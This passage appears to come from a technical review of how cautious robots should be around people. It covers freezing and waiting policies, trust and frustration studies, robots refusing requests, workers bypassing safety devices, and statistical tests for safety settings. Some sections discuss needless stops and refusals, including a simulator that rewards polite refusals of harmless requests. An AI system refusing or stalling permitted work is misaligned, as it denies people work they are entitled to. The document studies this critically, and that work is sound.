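| Never | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 s | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 2.0 s | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Malmir and colleagues call a temporary stop "the safer failure" among real people, even though the last row, read literally, implies that a more cautious robot is slower and also more dangerous. It would be strange to apply that conclusion to a hospital, where most people don't walk into a stationary machine in plain view. They attribute the low timeout rate to their rewards and simulator. Before any test with people, they want simulated pedestrians that yield realistically and an explicit limit on collisions, such as a control barrier function, instead of a reward weight.

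They also retrained the policy eight times to test one of its inputs. Six of the resulting policies stood still when the room was empty, but all eight moved normally with at least one pedestrian present. The paper doesn't explain why, though only about one training episode in eleven had no pedestrians. Someone who tested the robot only at busy times would miss this fault.

### What simulated pedestrians can show

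The two studies can't be compared by their collision rates. With ten people, TASC's room has 0.1 people per square metre. The densest crowd in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* was 23 times as dense, yet fewer runs had a collision. The studies differ in their robots, routes and episode lengths, and in how their simulated pedestrians behave, which also affects the collision rate.

How pedestrians behave during training also affects what a policy learns. A robot learns to push in if they always yield, and it learns that stopping is pointless if they walk into it when it stops. An easy check would be to run the finished policy with both kinds of pedestrian. A large difference in collisions would show that the policy depends heavily on how the people around it behave.

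Simulated crowds are still useful for comparing methods against the same pedestrians and for exposing faults, such as the sudden failure at 17 people or the robot that fails to cross an empty room. They can't be used to predict how often a robot will hit visitors in a hospital. The cafeteria runs are better evidence that people make way for a robot, because the customers chose for themselves whether to move, but those runs tested an older planner, not a learned policy. TASC has also run on a physical robot, but at half speed and with five virtual pedestrians, and the robot couldn't detect real ones.

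### Deciding how long to wait

Some obstacles, such as a cart left in an aisle, can't move out of the robot's way. If the robot can't pass safely, it has to wait or take another route. In *OSCAR* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns how long different kinds of obstacle usually stay and uses this to decide how long to wait before giving up.

A simplified version of their calculation gives a useful rule. Let D be the extra time the detour takes, S(t) the probability that the obstacle is still there after t seconds, and f(t) the probability density of it leaving at time t. If the robot waits for up to W seconds and then takes the detour, its expected delay is

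J(W) = ∫₀ᵂ t·f(t) dt + S(W)·(W + D)

The integral covers obstacles that leave in time, and the other term covers those that don't. Since S falls at the rate f, differentiating gives

dJ/dW = S(W) − D·f(W)

Waiting longer reduces the expected delay as long as this is negative, which means as long as

f(W)/S(W) > 1/D

The robot should wait while the chance per second that the way clears, given that it hasn't cleared yet, exceeds 1/D, where D is the detour time in seconds. Each extra second of waiting adds one second to the trip, but if the way clears in that second, the robot saves the D seconds the detour would take.

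Suppose 60% of obstacles leave after 10 seconds on average, with a constant chance per second, and 40% never leave. The detour takes 60 seconds. Then S(t) = 0.4 + 0.6e^(−t/10) and f(t) = 0.06e^(−t/10). The chance that the way clears, f(t)/S(t), starts at 6% per second, well above 1/60, or 1.7%. It falls to 1/60 when e^(−t/10) = 0.4/3, which happens after 10 × ln 7.5, or about 20 seconds.

| Longest wait before the detour | Expected delay |
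|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 s |
| 10 s | 45 s |
| 20 s | 42 s |
| 40 s | 47 s |
| 60 s | 54 s |

The longer the robot waits, the less likely the obstacle is to clear, because a growing share of the obstacles still in place are the kind that never leaves. After 20 seconds, that share is 83%. The delay changes little for waits between 10 and 40 seconds, so a rough estimate of how long obstacles stay is good enough.

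A camera that could distinguish obstacles that will leave from those that won't would help more than fine-tuning the waiting time. The robot would wait for the first kind to leave, which takes 10 seconds on average, and immediately go around the second, which takes 60. Its expected delay would drop from 42 seconds to 30. Neither the waiting rule nor the camera requires the robot to pass closer to people, so the time saved doesn't come from a weaker safety constraint.

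The rule works as stated when the chance of clearing falls over time. If a lift door always opens after exactly 20 seconds, its chance of opening in any given second is zero until then, so the rule would immediately send the robot on a 60-second detour. OSCAR avoids this mistake by comparing the expected delay for every waiting time worth considering, up to a maximum.

### Learning how long obstacles stay

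If a robot gives up waiting before an obstacle moves, it never learns how long the obstacle would have stayed. Suppose a robot has waited for five chairs to be moved. Two were moved after 10 and 20 seconds, and it gave up on the other three after 15, 30 and 30 seconds. If it ignored those three, it would conclude that every chair is moved within 20 seconds.

OSCAR uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics that counts each chair for as long as the robot watched it. One of five chairs left at 10 seconds, so 80% remained. One of the three chairs still under observation left at 20 seconds, so the estimate fell to two-thirds of 80%, or 53%. In a simulation with a true average remaining time of 246 seconds, OSCAR's estimate was 241 seconds with this method and 206 seconds when it discarded unfinished observations.

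Sahak and colleagues compared OSCAR with fixed rules in simulated trips past people, chairs, bins and tubes. Each figure is an average over 100 runs of 1,000 trips.

| Rule | Time to goal | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 265 s | 0 s |
| Always wait | 218 s | 186 s |
| Wait for people, detour round objects | 211 s | 29 s |
| OSCAR | 161 s | 122 s |
| OSCAR with the true probabilities | 159 s | 122 s |

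OSCAR's robot stood still for about three-quarters of each trip, yet it arrived first among the robots that had to learn or guess. The robot that waited only for people had a much lower freezing rate but took 50 seconds longer. Part of OSCAR's gain came from remembering earlier blockages when planning a route, since a version without this memory took 186 seconds. OSCAR needed fewer than 20 observations of each kind of obstacle to come within 1% of the version that knew the true probabilities.

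A real robot then made 50 trips through a university atrium, and its trip times fell with experience until they settled at about 200 seconds. It waited for people and mostly went around tubes. This shows that the system runs on hardware, but the researchers staged the obstacles and drew the obstacles' departure times from distributions they chose.

OSCAR may still wait when it doesn't need to. When it estimates the cost of a detour, it assumes the robot will commit to the new route, though in practice the robot could change plans again. Sahak and colleagues say this can make the estimate too high, so the robot waits too often. OSCAR also uses the same chance of blockage for every corridor, whether it leads to the canteen or a store cupboard.

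In these experiments, a waiting robot did not make anything leave sooner. Someone chatting in a corridor may well step aside when they notice the robot, and Trautman and Krause wanted planners to include this kind of cooperation. A robot that learned from real encounters would learn some of it, because its records would include people who moved for it. But those records would depend on how the robot approached and where it stopped, so the hospital might have to collect them again after changing either.

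## How waiting, stopping and refusing affect frustration and trust

OSCAR's robot reached its goal sooner by standing still for much of each trip, but someone who meets it in a corridor sees only that it isn't moving. They may get annoyed or start to doubt that the robot works. Either reaction can affect safety as well as comfort, because workers sometimes switch off a safety device that keeps getting in their way.

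### Four reactions and how to measure them

A person can be annoyed by a robot and still expect it to do its job, so it helps to measure these reactions separately.

| Reaction | What it is | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | How annoyed or discouraged a person feels | One of the six ratings in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire |
| Trust | The attitude that the robot will help when the outcome is uncertain | A single rating, often from 1 to 7, or a longer questionnaire |
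| Reliance | What a person does, such as handing work to the robot or leaving it unwatched | Share of tasks handed over, takeovers, time spent watching |
| Perceived reliability | How strongly a person believes that the robot will succeed at its task | Bets on the robot's success |

Frustration is one of six NASA-TLX ratings, along with mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance and effort, so an average over all six can hide a change in frustration. If needless waits raise frustration by 30 points out of 100 and leave the other ratings unchanged, the average rises by only 5. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm with two speeds and two safety distances on people who were not experts. Overall workload was almost the same in all four combinations, but people rated the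 robot differently on scales such as aggressive to gentle.

Trust questionnaires also differ in what they cover. *Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction* describes a ten-item questionnaire for industrial robots, in which two items concern how fast the robot moves and picks things up. Changing the robot's speed could change the trust score without changing anyone's belief that the robot will do its job.

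### Waits that people know about in advance

*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) tested how the length of a wait affects trust and reliance. People had to identify the emotions in 40 photographs of faces. For each one, a partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the person chose whether to let the partner answer or to answer themselves. In the first experiment, held online, 100 people had a partner described as an AI, a robot or a human. In the second, 19 students sat facing a small talking robot.

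Trust and reliance (the share of questions that people handed over) both fell as the announced wait grew. Online, a wait one standard deviation longer, about 5.8 seconds, was associated with trust 0.73 standard deviations lower (standardised coefficient β = −0.73). Face to face, the coefficient for trust was −0.26. For reliance, the coefficients were −0.72 online and −0.39 face to face.

In the face-to-face experiment, the wait explained only 7% of the variation in trust. Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that people differ more in how they react to a robot that is physically present. Part of the gap between the online and face-to-face results may also come from the analysis, which used group averages instead of each person's ratings. Each average covered about 15 people online and about four face to face, so individual differences cancelled out less in the face-to-face experiment.

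The waits had nothing to do with safety, and people never saw their partner's answers, so they had little except the wait to judge the partner by. They also knew before choosing how long the wait would be, so someone who declined a 20-second answer may simply have wanted to finish sooner. A worker whose robot arm stops usually gets no such warning and often can't take over the job.

Maehigashi and Yamada propose that designers could lengthen waits for people who trust a robot too much. That seems a poor reason to keep needless waits in a safety system, because people can't tell from a longer wait when the robot is likely to fail.

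### Direct measurements of frustration

The clearest measurements of frustration come from a chatbot study, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), which gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant that began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Average frustration on the NASA-TLX was between 10.3 and 16.9 out of 100, and the length of the wait did not significantly affect it. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though the longer waits sometimes led to frustration or doubts about its reliability.

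These waits covered almost the same range as Maehigashi and Yamada's, but longer ones improved people's opinion instead of lowering it. The chatbot's users could read its replies, and each experienced only one length of wait, so someone who always waited 20 seconds had no faster replies to compare with. Maehigashi and Yamada's participants experienced every length from 1 to 20 seconds in one session.

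There is less evidence about frustration with robots. *FlowAct (2024)* describes trials of a talking hospital robot that usually took 5 to 10 seconds to respond. Most people were not very frustrated, but those who were mainly blamed the delay. People with experience of robotics minded it more, possibly because they expected a faster response.

How much a robot's slowness bothers someone also depends on how fast they work. In *Optimizing Human–Robot Teaming Performance through Q-Learning-Based Task Load Adjustment* (Korivand, Galvani and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm brought parts to 22 students, who measured them. Some students finished measuring before the next part arrived, while others fell behind. A pause by the arm would keep the faster students waiting but give the slower ones time to catch up, so the two effects could cancel out in an average over both groups.

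### How a freeze compares with other failures

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, people staked $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The perceived reliability score is this confidence rating, made negative if they bet on the coin, so it runs from −5 to +5.

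Each person first saw one of eleven videos. In the freeze video, the arm moved to the bottle, stood still for 15 seconds and returned to its resting position without picking it up. Other videos showed a failed grasp or the arm moving the wrong object. Five more videos showed the same failures followed immediately by a success. The table gives the average change in perceived reliability after the first video.

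| What the arm did | Without a later success | With a success straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grasp the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | | +1.31 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak. Violette and colleagues had planned to require a corrected significance value (q) below 0.05, but the test comparing the five failures gave 0.068. With about 30 people per video, the standard errors are 0.8 to 0.9 points, so the gap between the freeze and the failed grasp could easily be chance. The flask result is also hard to interpret, because 42% of viewers thought the arm had done its task.

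Success made a much clearer difference. Perceived reliability fell by 1.64 points on average after videos of failure alone and rose by 1.12 after videos that included a success. Ratings after a freeze followed by a success did not differ significantly from those after an immediate success. This suggests that viewers minded the unfinished task more than the 15-second delay, which is encouraging for robots that wait and then continue. But the viewers did not need the bottle moved, and a co-worker who loses 15 seconds each time may be less forgiving.

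After everyone had seen two more successful videos, 95% of them bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had shown only a failure still scored it lower, at 3.88 compared with 4.58. They had also seen one fewer success, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the failure had a lasting effect. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) likewise found that trust in a driving simulator fell immediately after the automation failed and then fully recovered.

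An overcautious robot stops many times, so people's reactions to a single failure are only a partial guide to how they will respond to it. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested repeated failures with 54 people in a physical task. Both earlier failures and the latest one affected trust, and a series of identical failures reduced it less than a mixed series. People may find it easier to get used to a robot that always stops in the same situation than one that stops unpredictably, though this experiment did not test safety stops.

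### When a stop seems polite

*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier web survey by Tsui and colleagues, which showed people videos of robots passing someone. Viewers rated a robot that stopped as the most polite and the most trusted, and one that passed quickly as the worst on both.

Shiba and colleagues then tested a delivery robot on 42 employees of their own company, in a mock-up of an apartment corridor. When it met someone head-on, the robot kept a constant speed, slowed within 1.2 metres of them, stopped within that distance, or moved to the side of the corridor from 8 metres away. People rated the early move as safer and smoother than all the others. They also rated it as significantly more polite than slowing or keeping a constant speed, but not significantly more so than stopping. One participant disliked the robot stopping because "it also kind of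 stops me". In an earlier pilot with ten people, stopping had generally received the lowest ratings.

The early move also put the robot 20 centimetres closer to the wall, so some of the move's higher rating may come from the extra room it left people. Moving early worked only where the robot could see far enough ahead. At a blind corner, no behaviour was clearly better than the others, and many people hardly noticed a difference.

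A stop seems polite in a corridor while a freeze makes a robot seem unreliable, and the reason may be that people in the corridor can see that the robot has stopped because they are in front of it. Viewers of the frozen arm saw no reason for it to stop. Stopping could also reassure people by showing that the robot has noticed them, as one of Shiba and colleagues' participants said that a robot that recognises and responds to people gives a sense of security.

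The person's role matters too. A passer-by gets the right of way and loses nothing if the parcel arrives late, but someone waiting for that parcel is delayed by every stop. *But where are you going*, which draws on studies of people who work around mobile robots, notes that most research on robot motion was done in laboratories or public spaces and that different factors may matter most in industry. The web survey's ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how warehouse workers feel after dozens of stops in a shift.

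The stops also differ in length. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s needs about two seconds to cover the last 1.2 metres and pass the delivery robot, which is 1.13 metres long. The arm froze for 15 seconds. According to older research on computers cited by Tan and colleagues, people's attention begins to drift after about 10 seconds. None of these experiments varied the reason, the person's role and the length of the stop separately, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

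### Telling people why the robot is waiting

If people accept a stop more readily when they can see the reason for it, they might also do so when the robot explains a reason they can't see. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested this in a firefighting computer game with 38 players. Halfway through, the player called the robot to help with a fire, and it came 30 seconds late. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

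The game repeatedly asked players how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the gap at the end was statistically significant. A longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. These falls are so similar that the questionnaire doesn't show a benefit from explaining, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant.

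The comparison was also between a good reason and a curt reply, not between an explanation and silence. Saving someone's life is an unusually good reason to be late. People would probably be less sympathetic to "My camera may have detected a person", especially if they could see that nobody was there.

An explanation also has to be true, which is difficult when a learned policy causes the stall. A safety filter can report that it has stopped the robot because a person is within 1.2 metres. If the hospital trolley in the earlier log had displayed "Waiting for someone to pass" the whole time it stood still, the message would have been false for the last 25 seconds, when the policy had failed to restart. Staff who saw that message in an empty corridor might stop believing it, so the trolley should show it only while the filter is holding it back. After that, "Stopped, please call for help" would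 be more useful.

### Refusing a dangerous request

Refusing a request outright can improve people's opinion of a robot if they can see that the request was dangerous. In *When Robots Say No*, which shares its main title with the firefighting study, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) had 54 people read ten short scenarios. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeys, refuses and expresses concern that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

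People rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it obeyed a clearly risky request, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. The difference is large, but the participants were mostly 18 to 24 years old and lived in Ukraine, and they were judging written descriptions. The study didn't include harmless requests, so it doesn't show how people react when a robot refuses one. It also didn't include a plain refusal, so it doesn't show whether the concern or the alternative increased trust.

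Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build *EED Gym*, a simulator in which a robot receives commands and learns when to refuse them. They compared four training methods, first with the kinds of simulated user seen in training, then in stress tests with unfamiliar users and altered conditions, such as noisier risk estimates. Harm is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that caused harm. Trust ranges from 0 to 1.

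| Training method | Harm, familiar | Harm, stress | Refusals per run, familiar | Refusals per run, stress | Trust, familiar | Trust, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Fixed penalties, policy with memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Action mask | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

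Harm was lowest and trust highest with the action mask in both tests. The mask did not eliminate unsafe compliance, though Kuzmenko and Shvai claim in their abstract that it did. They describe the Lagrangian policy as the one that refuses too readily, but the masked policy refused slightly more often in the stress tests.

The trust figures were calculated with a formula rather than measured in people. Simulated trust rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal, falls after a violation, and otherwise fades over time. The formula has no specific penalty for needless refusals. A robot that turned down harmless requests with a polite explanation would therefore gain trust in this simulator, while a real user would presumably soon stop asking. As a result, the comparison can't show which training method best avoids the social harm of overcaution.

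Research on automated driving comes closer to testing needless caution. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving (2023)* describes an experiment where a simulated car asked the driver eight times to take over. For one group, four of the requests were false alarms, and for another, the car missed four of the eight real events. The paper cites earlier findings that both kinds of error reduce trust in automated systems. A similar test for robots would mix harmless and dangerous requests and count wrong refusals and wrong acceptances.

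### When workers disable the safeguard

People who lose patience with a safety device may disable or bypass it. Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that 27.2% of the machines they knew had safeguards that workers had disabled or bypassed. The change was temporary, for particular jobs, on 17.2% of machines and permanent on 10%. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it also exposes people who don't know about it.

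Workers usually did this when a safeguard slowed a task or made it impossible. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%), all jobs that may require watching a moving machine up close. KANBrief (2012) likewise reports that limits on visibility and on the pace of work give people a continual incentive to disable protective devices, even on machines that have safe modes for these jobs.

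About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. The figure was about 15% for light barriers, pressure mats and similar devices, which DGUV explains people generally find less of a hindrance. This favours scanners over fences for robot arms, but a scanner that keeps stopping the arm for passers-by may lose that advantage.

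The percentages are estimates by people who chose to take part, and they cover machines in general, not robots specifically. The survey supports the view that obstructive safeguards tempt people to bypass them, but it didn't record how often each safeguard stopped its machine needlessly, so it can't show how many needless stops it takes before people are tempted.

A strict safeguard can be less safe than a looser one if workers bypass it. Suppose an arm causes one dangerous event per 10,000 approaches under a strict rule, three under a looser rule, and 50 with its safeguard off. Suppose also that workers never switch off the looser safeguard. If they switch off the strict one for 10% of approaches, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 events per 10,000, almost twice the looser rule's rate. The strict rule is safer only if they switch it off for less than about 4% of approaches.

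There are other ways to remove the temptation to bypass safeguards besides loosening the rule. When DGUV asked what would help prevent bypassing, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that tell people from machinery. Management also matters, since in companies where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

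### Testing a cautious and a less cautious setting

A user test that compares two settings should change only one thing. Lopez and colleagues' experiment is a good model because it varies speed and safety distance separately, so a reader can tell which one people minded. An installer might compare margins of 0.35 and 0.25 metres in the standard separation formula and keep everything else the same. Both settings have to meet the safety requirement before anyone works beside the robot, because a user test is far too small to detect rare injuries.

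Each person should work with both settings, and a randomly chosen half should start with the cautious one. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between individuals. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in frustration on a 100-point scale, the installer needs about 32 people who try both settings, or about 126 if each person tries only one. These numbers assume a standard deviation of 20 points, both between people and for the change within a person.

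Trying both settings can exaggerate the difference between them, because people notice a wait more when they have just worked without it. The contrast between the chatbot and the announced waits suggests this effect could be large. The installer can check for it by comparing only each person's first session, though with 32 people this will reveal only big differences. Participants should not know which setting is which, and any messages from the robot should be the same under both.

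The sessions need a realistic mix of situations. If nobody comes dangerously close, every stop is needless and the less cautious setting is bound to look better. The researchers could script the same harmless approaches for both settings and use a dummy for the dangerous ones. They could then replay the logs to see which stops were needless, how close the robot came to people, and whether people moved closer to it under one setting.

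The timing of the questions also matters. Webb and colleagues found that an explanation had almost no benefit when measured just after the refusal, but a clear benefit when measured at the end of the game. Asking a single trust question after selected stops, and again at the end of each session, would capture both the drop in trust and the recovery. Frustration needs its own rating in addition to its place in the workload average. Having people place a small bet before some tasks can measure how reliable they think the robot is. Researchers can measure reliance by counting how often people hand over an optional task, watch the robot instead of working, or take over from it.

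The researchers should name one main outcome in advance, because correcting for several tests makes each one harder to pass, as it did for Violette and colleagues. They should also decide how large a difference would matter. As in the Princeton driving study, a difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two settings feel the same. If an increase of five points in frustration would be acceptable, the whole confidence interval for the increase has to lie below five before they can say that the cautious setting adds little frustration.

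People who depend on the robot should be analyzed separately from people who only walk past it, and neither group should consist of the developer's staff. A one-hour session can't show what people do once they are used to the robot, so after the experiment the installer could alternate the settings from week to week on the factory floor and record every override, muted alarm and scanner covered with tape.

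## Choosing how cautious the robot should be

Before comparing two settings in a user test, a team has to find settings worth comparing and show that they are safe enough. Engineers can usually adjust several things, and not all of them affect safety.

| Setting | More cautious when | Can it change while the robot runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance C in the separation formula | Larger | Yes |
| Gain γ of the safety filter | Usually lower | Yes |
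| Cost budget d used in training | Smaller | Usually not, because the policy needs retraining |
| Patience before a detour | Neither | Yes |
| Speed | Lower | Yes |

It makes sense to tune patience first, since it can save time without bringing the robot closer to anyone.

The table has "usually" for γ because the gain has two effects. While the robot is outside the forbidden zone, a higher γ lets it approach faster. If it is already 0.1 metres inside, the same condition makes it retreat at 0.1γ m/s, which is 0.1 m/s for γ = 1 and 1 m/s for γ = 10. In *SPARK*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filter on a simulated humanoid and found that a low gain held the robot back when nothing was wrong and made it slow to respond to danger, while a high one made it overreact to trivial violations.

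### Sweeping one setting over the same scenes

An engineer can see what a setting does by running the robot at many values of it while keeping everything else the same, including the test scenes. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, built an early benchmark for this. They saved 40 scenes of 30 seconds each, in which a simulated person and a robot both head for a series of goals, and ran five control methods through them on four kinds of simulated robot. The efficiency score is the number of goals the robot reaches. The safety score drops when the robot rushes towards the person, and drops more the closer they are.

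Each setting gives one point on a graph of safety against efficiency, and the outer edge of all the points is the method's trade-off curve. Wei and Liu draw this edge by connecting the outermost points with straight lines. A robot could match a point halfway along a line by alternating between two settings, as the robot in the crossing example alternates between crossing and waiting. There may be no single setting that matches that point.

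The best method depended on the robot. On the simplest robot, a ball that moves freely on a plane, a filter based on a barrier function reached up to 6.07 goals without a collision, the second-best result of the five methods. On a four-joint arm, it reached 2.53, the worst result. Copying a method or setting from a different robot is therefore risky.

In these scenes the person ignored the robot, and the robot generally reached fewer goals at safer settings. Wei and Liu kept the person unresponsive so that every method would face the same test, and because they argue that a controller should not count on people to avoid collisions. When they let the simulated person react to the robot, efficiency no longer fell as safety rose, which they attribute to the person's cooperation. This fits the cafeteria experiment, where a robot that expected people to make room did better. But Wei and Liu show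 only one such result, for a two-joint arm, and they changed the efficiency score to also count the person's goals. A cautious robot that lets the person go first then gets credit for the person's progress, so the scoring may explain part of the improvement.

A wide sweep of parameter values also makes it more likely that the best value did well partly by luck. Sun and colleagues tried roughly 120 values of each method's main parameter, from 0 to 1,000. The best value's performance probably depends partly on the particular scenes tested, so an engineer should test it again on scenes that the sweep did not use.

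*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol that comes fairly close to replaying a real scene, though nobody can do so exactly. The testers write down the success criteria before they start, and use an overlay of an earlier camera image to put objects back in the same place. They alternate between the policies within one session without knowing which is running, and someone who did not write the criteria scores the runs.

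### A worked choice between three settings

The following numbers are invented. A warehouse must choose one of three clearances for a mobile robot. It tests each in 600 trials on new scenes, in which a padded dummy crosses the robot's path. A clearance is acceptable only if the robot collides in at most 1% of its trials.

| Clearance | Collisions | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Trials with a needless stop |
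|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 of 600 | 0% | 0.5% | 21% |
| Middle | 2 of 600 | 0.33% | 1.05% | 8% |
| Loose | 9 of 600 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3% |

The upper limit is the highest collision rate still reasonably compatible with the results. For the strict setting, solving (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 0.5%. If the true rate were higher, the robot would have less than a 5% chance of completing 600 trials without a collision.

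Only the strict setting has an upper limit below 1%, so it is the only one the test shows to be acceptable. At the middle setting, the robot collided at a third of the permitted rate. That setting still failed, though it would have passed with one fewer collision. A setting with a true collision rate of 0.33% would fail a test of this size about 59% of the time.

The warehouse could start with the strict setting and keep testing the middle one. If the middle setting reaches 1,200 trials with 4 collisions, the upper limit on its collision rate falls to 0.76%. The warehouse could then switch to it and cut needless stops from 21% of trials to 8%. The loose setting probably isn't worth testing further, because the best estimate of its collision rate is 1.5%, though the true rate could still be below 1%.

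Extending a test after seeing the results, however, raises the chance of passing a setting that should fail. *Physical AI* warns that limits of this kind do not account for stopping whenever the results look good. Suppose the testers check after 600 trials and, if the setting fails, check again after 1,200. A setting with a true collision rate just above 1% would pass one of the two checks about 5.4% of the time, which exceeds the method's intended maximum of 5%, and each further extension would add to that. If the testers plan for two checks, they can allow a 2.5% chance of error at each. Four collisions in 1,200 trials then give an upper limit of 0.85%, so the setting still passes.

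The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* points out that shared set-ups or operators can make robot trials resemble each other, so 600 passes by the same dummy in the same aisle provide less evidence than 600 independent trials.

The 1% limit only makes sense alongside an estimate of how often such close encounters happen. It allows a collision every day if the robot has 100 of them a day, but only about one every four years if it has two a month.

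### Why tuning drifts towards risk

Needless stops are common enough to measure in a short test. About 115 trials per setting give an 80% chance of distinguishing a needless-stop rate of 21% from one of 8%. Collisions are rarer, so comparing their rates takes more trials. For the same chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 0.33% from one of 1.5%, a test needs about 1,050 trials per setting, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.33% takes about 6,200.

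This can push an engineer towards looser settings. Suppose the engineer tries the loose clearance for 50 trials. Needless stops fall from about ten to one or two, and there is a 47% chance of seeing no collisions, in which case the change appears to have no downside. After several rounds of such tests, the robot may be much more dangerous without anyone having decided to accept more risk. Staff complaints about needless stops add to the pressure.

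Measuring how close the robot came to the dummy, and not only whether it hit it, gets some information from every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, show how much graded results can save when comparing two policies. Their test starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of runs, multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how strongly one pair of runs can change the score. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The testers can therefore check the score after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

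In one simulated task, a test that gave partial credit for completed steps distinguished two policies after 38 runs of each. A leading test that used only success or failure took 154. Across five tasks on real robots, the reduction in runs was smaller, about a quarter.

These results measure task progress, not safety. The robot's closest distances to people could quickly show that one clearance setting keeps it farther away than another, but not that either setting leads to collisions in fewer than 1% of trials. An engineer can use these distances to reject bad settings early, but still has to count collisions before approving a good one.

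### Changing the pace while the robot runs

A level of caution that suits a crowded aisle wastes time in an empty one, so some researchers let the robot's behaviour vary. In *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control*, Jia and Chen (2025) trained robot arms whose pace a user can change during a task. The policy receives the time remaining on an internal countdown and a *time ratio* that sets how fast the countdown runs. With 4 seconds on the countdown, the arm should finish in 4 seconds at a ratio of 1 and in 8 seconds at 0.5. Training covered ratios from 0.2 to 1.

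Training first finds the shortest time the arm needs to do the task. It then rewards the arm for finishing on schedule and limits how fast the objects around it may move, with a tighter limit at lower ratios. Without this reward and limit, the policy often idled instead of using the extra time to move carefully.

At a ratio of 1, the arm placed a cube in a box in 3.25 seconds on average, compared with 6.24 for an ordinary policy, partly by sliding and tossing the cube. With twice the minimum time, it stacked real cubes in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 in 10 for the ordinary policy, even though the real cubes behaved differently from the simulated ones it had trained on. In simulation, playing the ordinary policy's movements more slowly did not help much.

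Going slower did not always help the time-aware policy either. When it poured 40 grains into a cup, intermediate ratios worked best, because very gentle pouring left some grains behind. With a stiff drawer, ratios between 0.3 and 0.7 worked worst. Slowing the arm down for safety could therefore make it fail more often.

The dial also doesn't control the risk to people. The limit covers the motion of objects, not the arm, and nothing in the training keeps the arm away from a person. An arm that may toss a cube to save time would need a separate safety filter before anyone worked beside it. Jia and Chen trained a separate policy for each task. They haven't run large studies of how people use the dial, which they leave to future work.

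### Letting a language model choose the safety mode

Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, let a language model choose how cautious an arm should be from what the user asks for. The model plans the steps of a task, then picks a controller mode and a set of limits. One mode stops the arm before any contact, another allows slow contact, and a third makes the arm yield when someone touches it. Engineers define the sets of limits in advance, including three for users with different levels of experience:

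| Set of limits | Fastest joint movement | Fastest contact with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.25 rad/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Intermediate | 0.4 rad/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Expert | 2.0 rad/s | 0.20 m/s |

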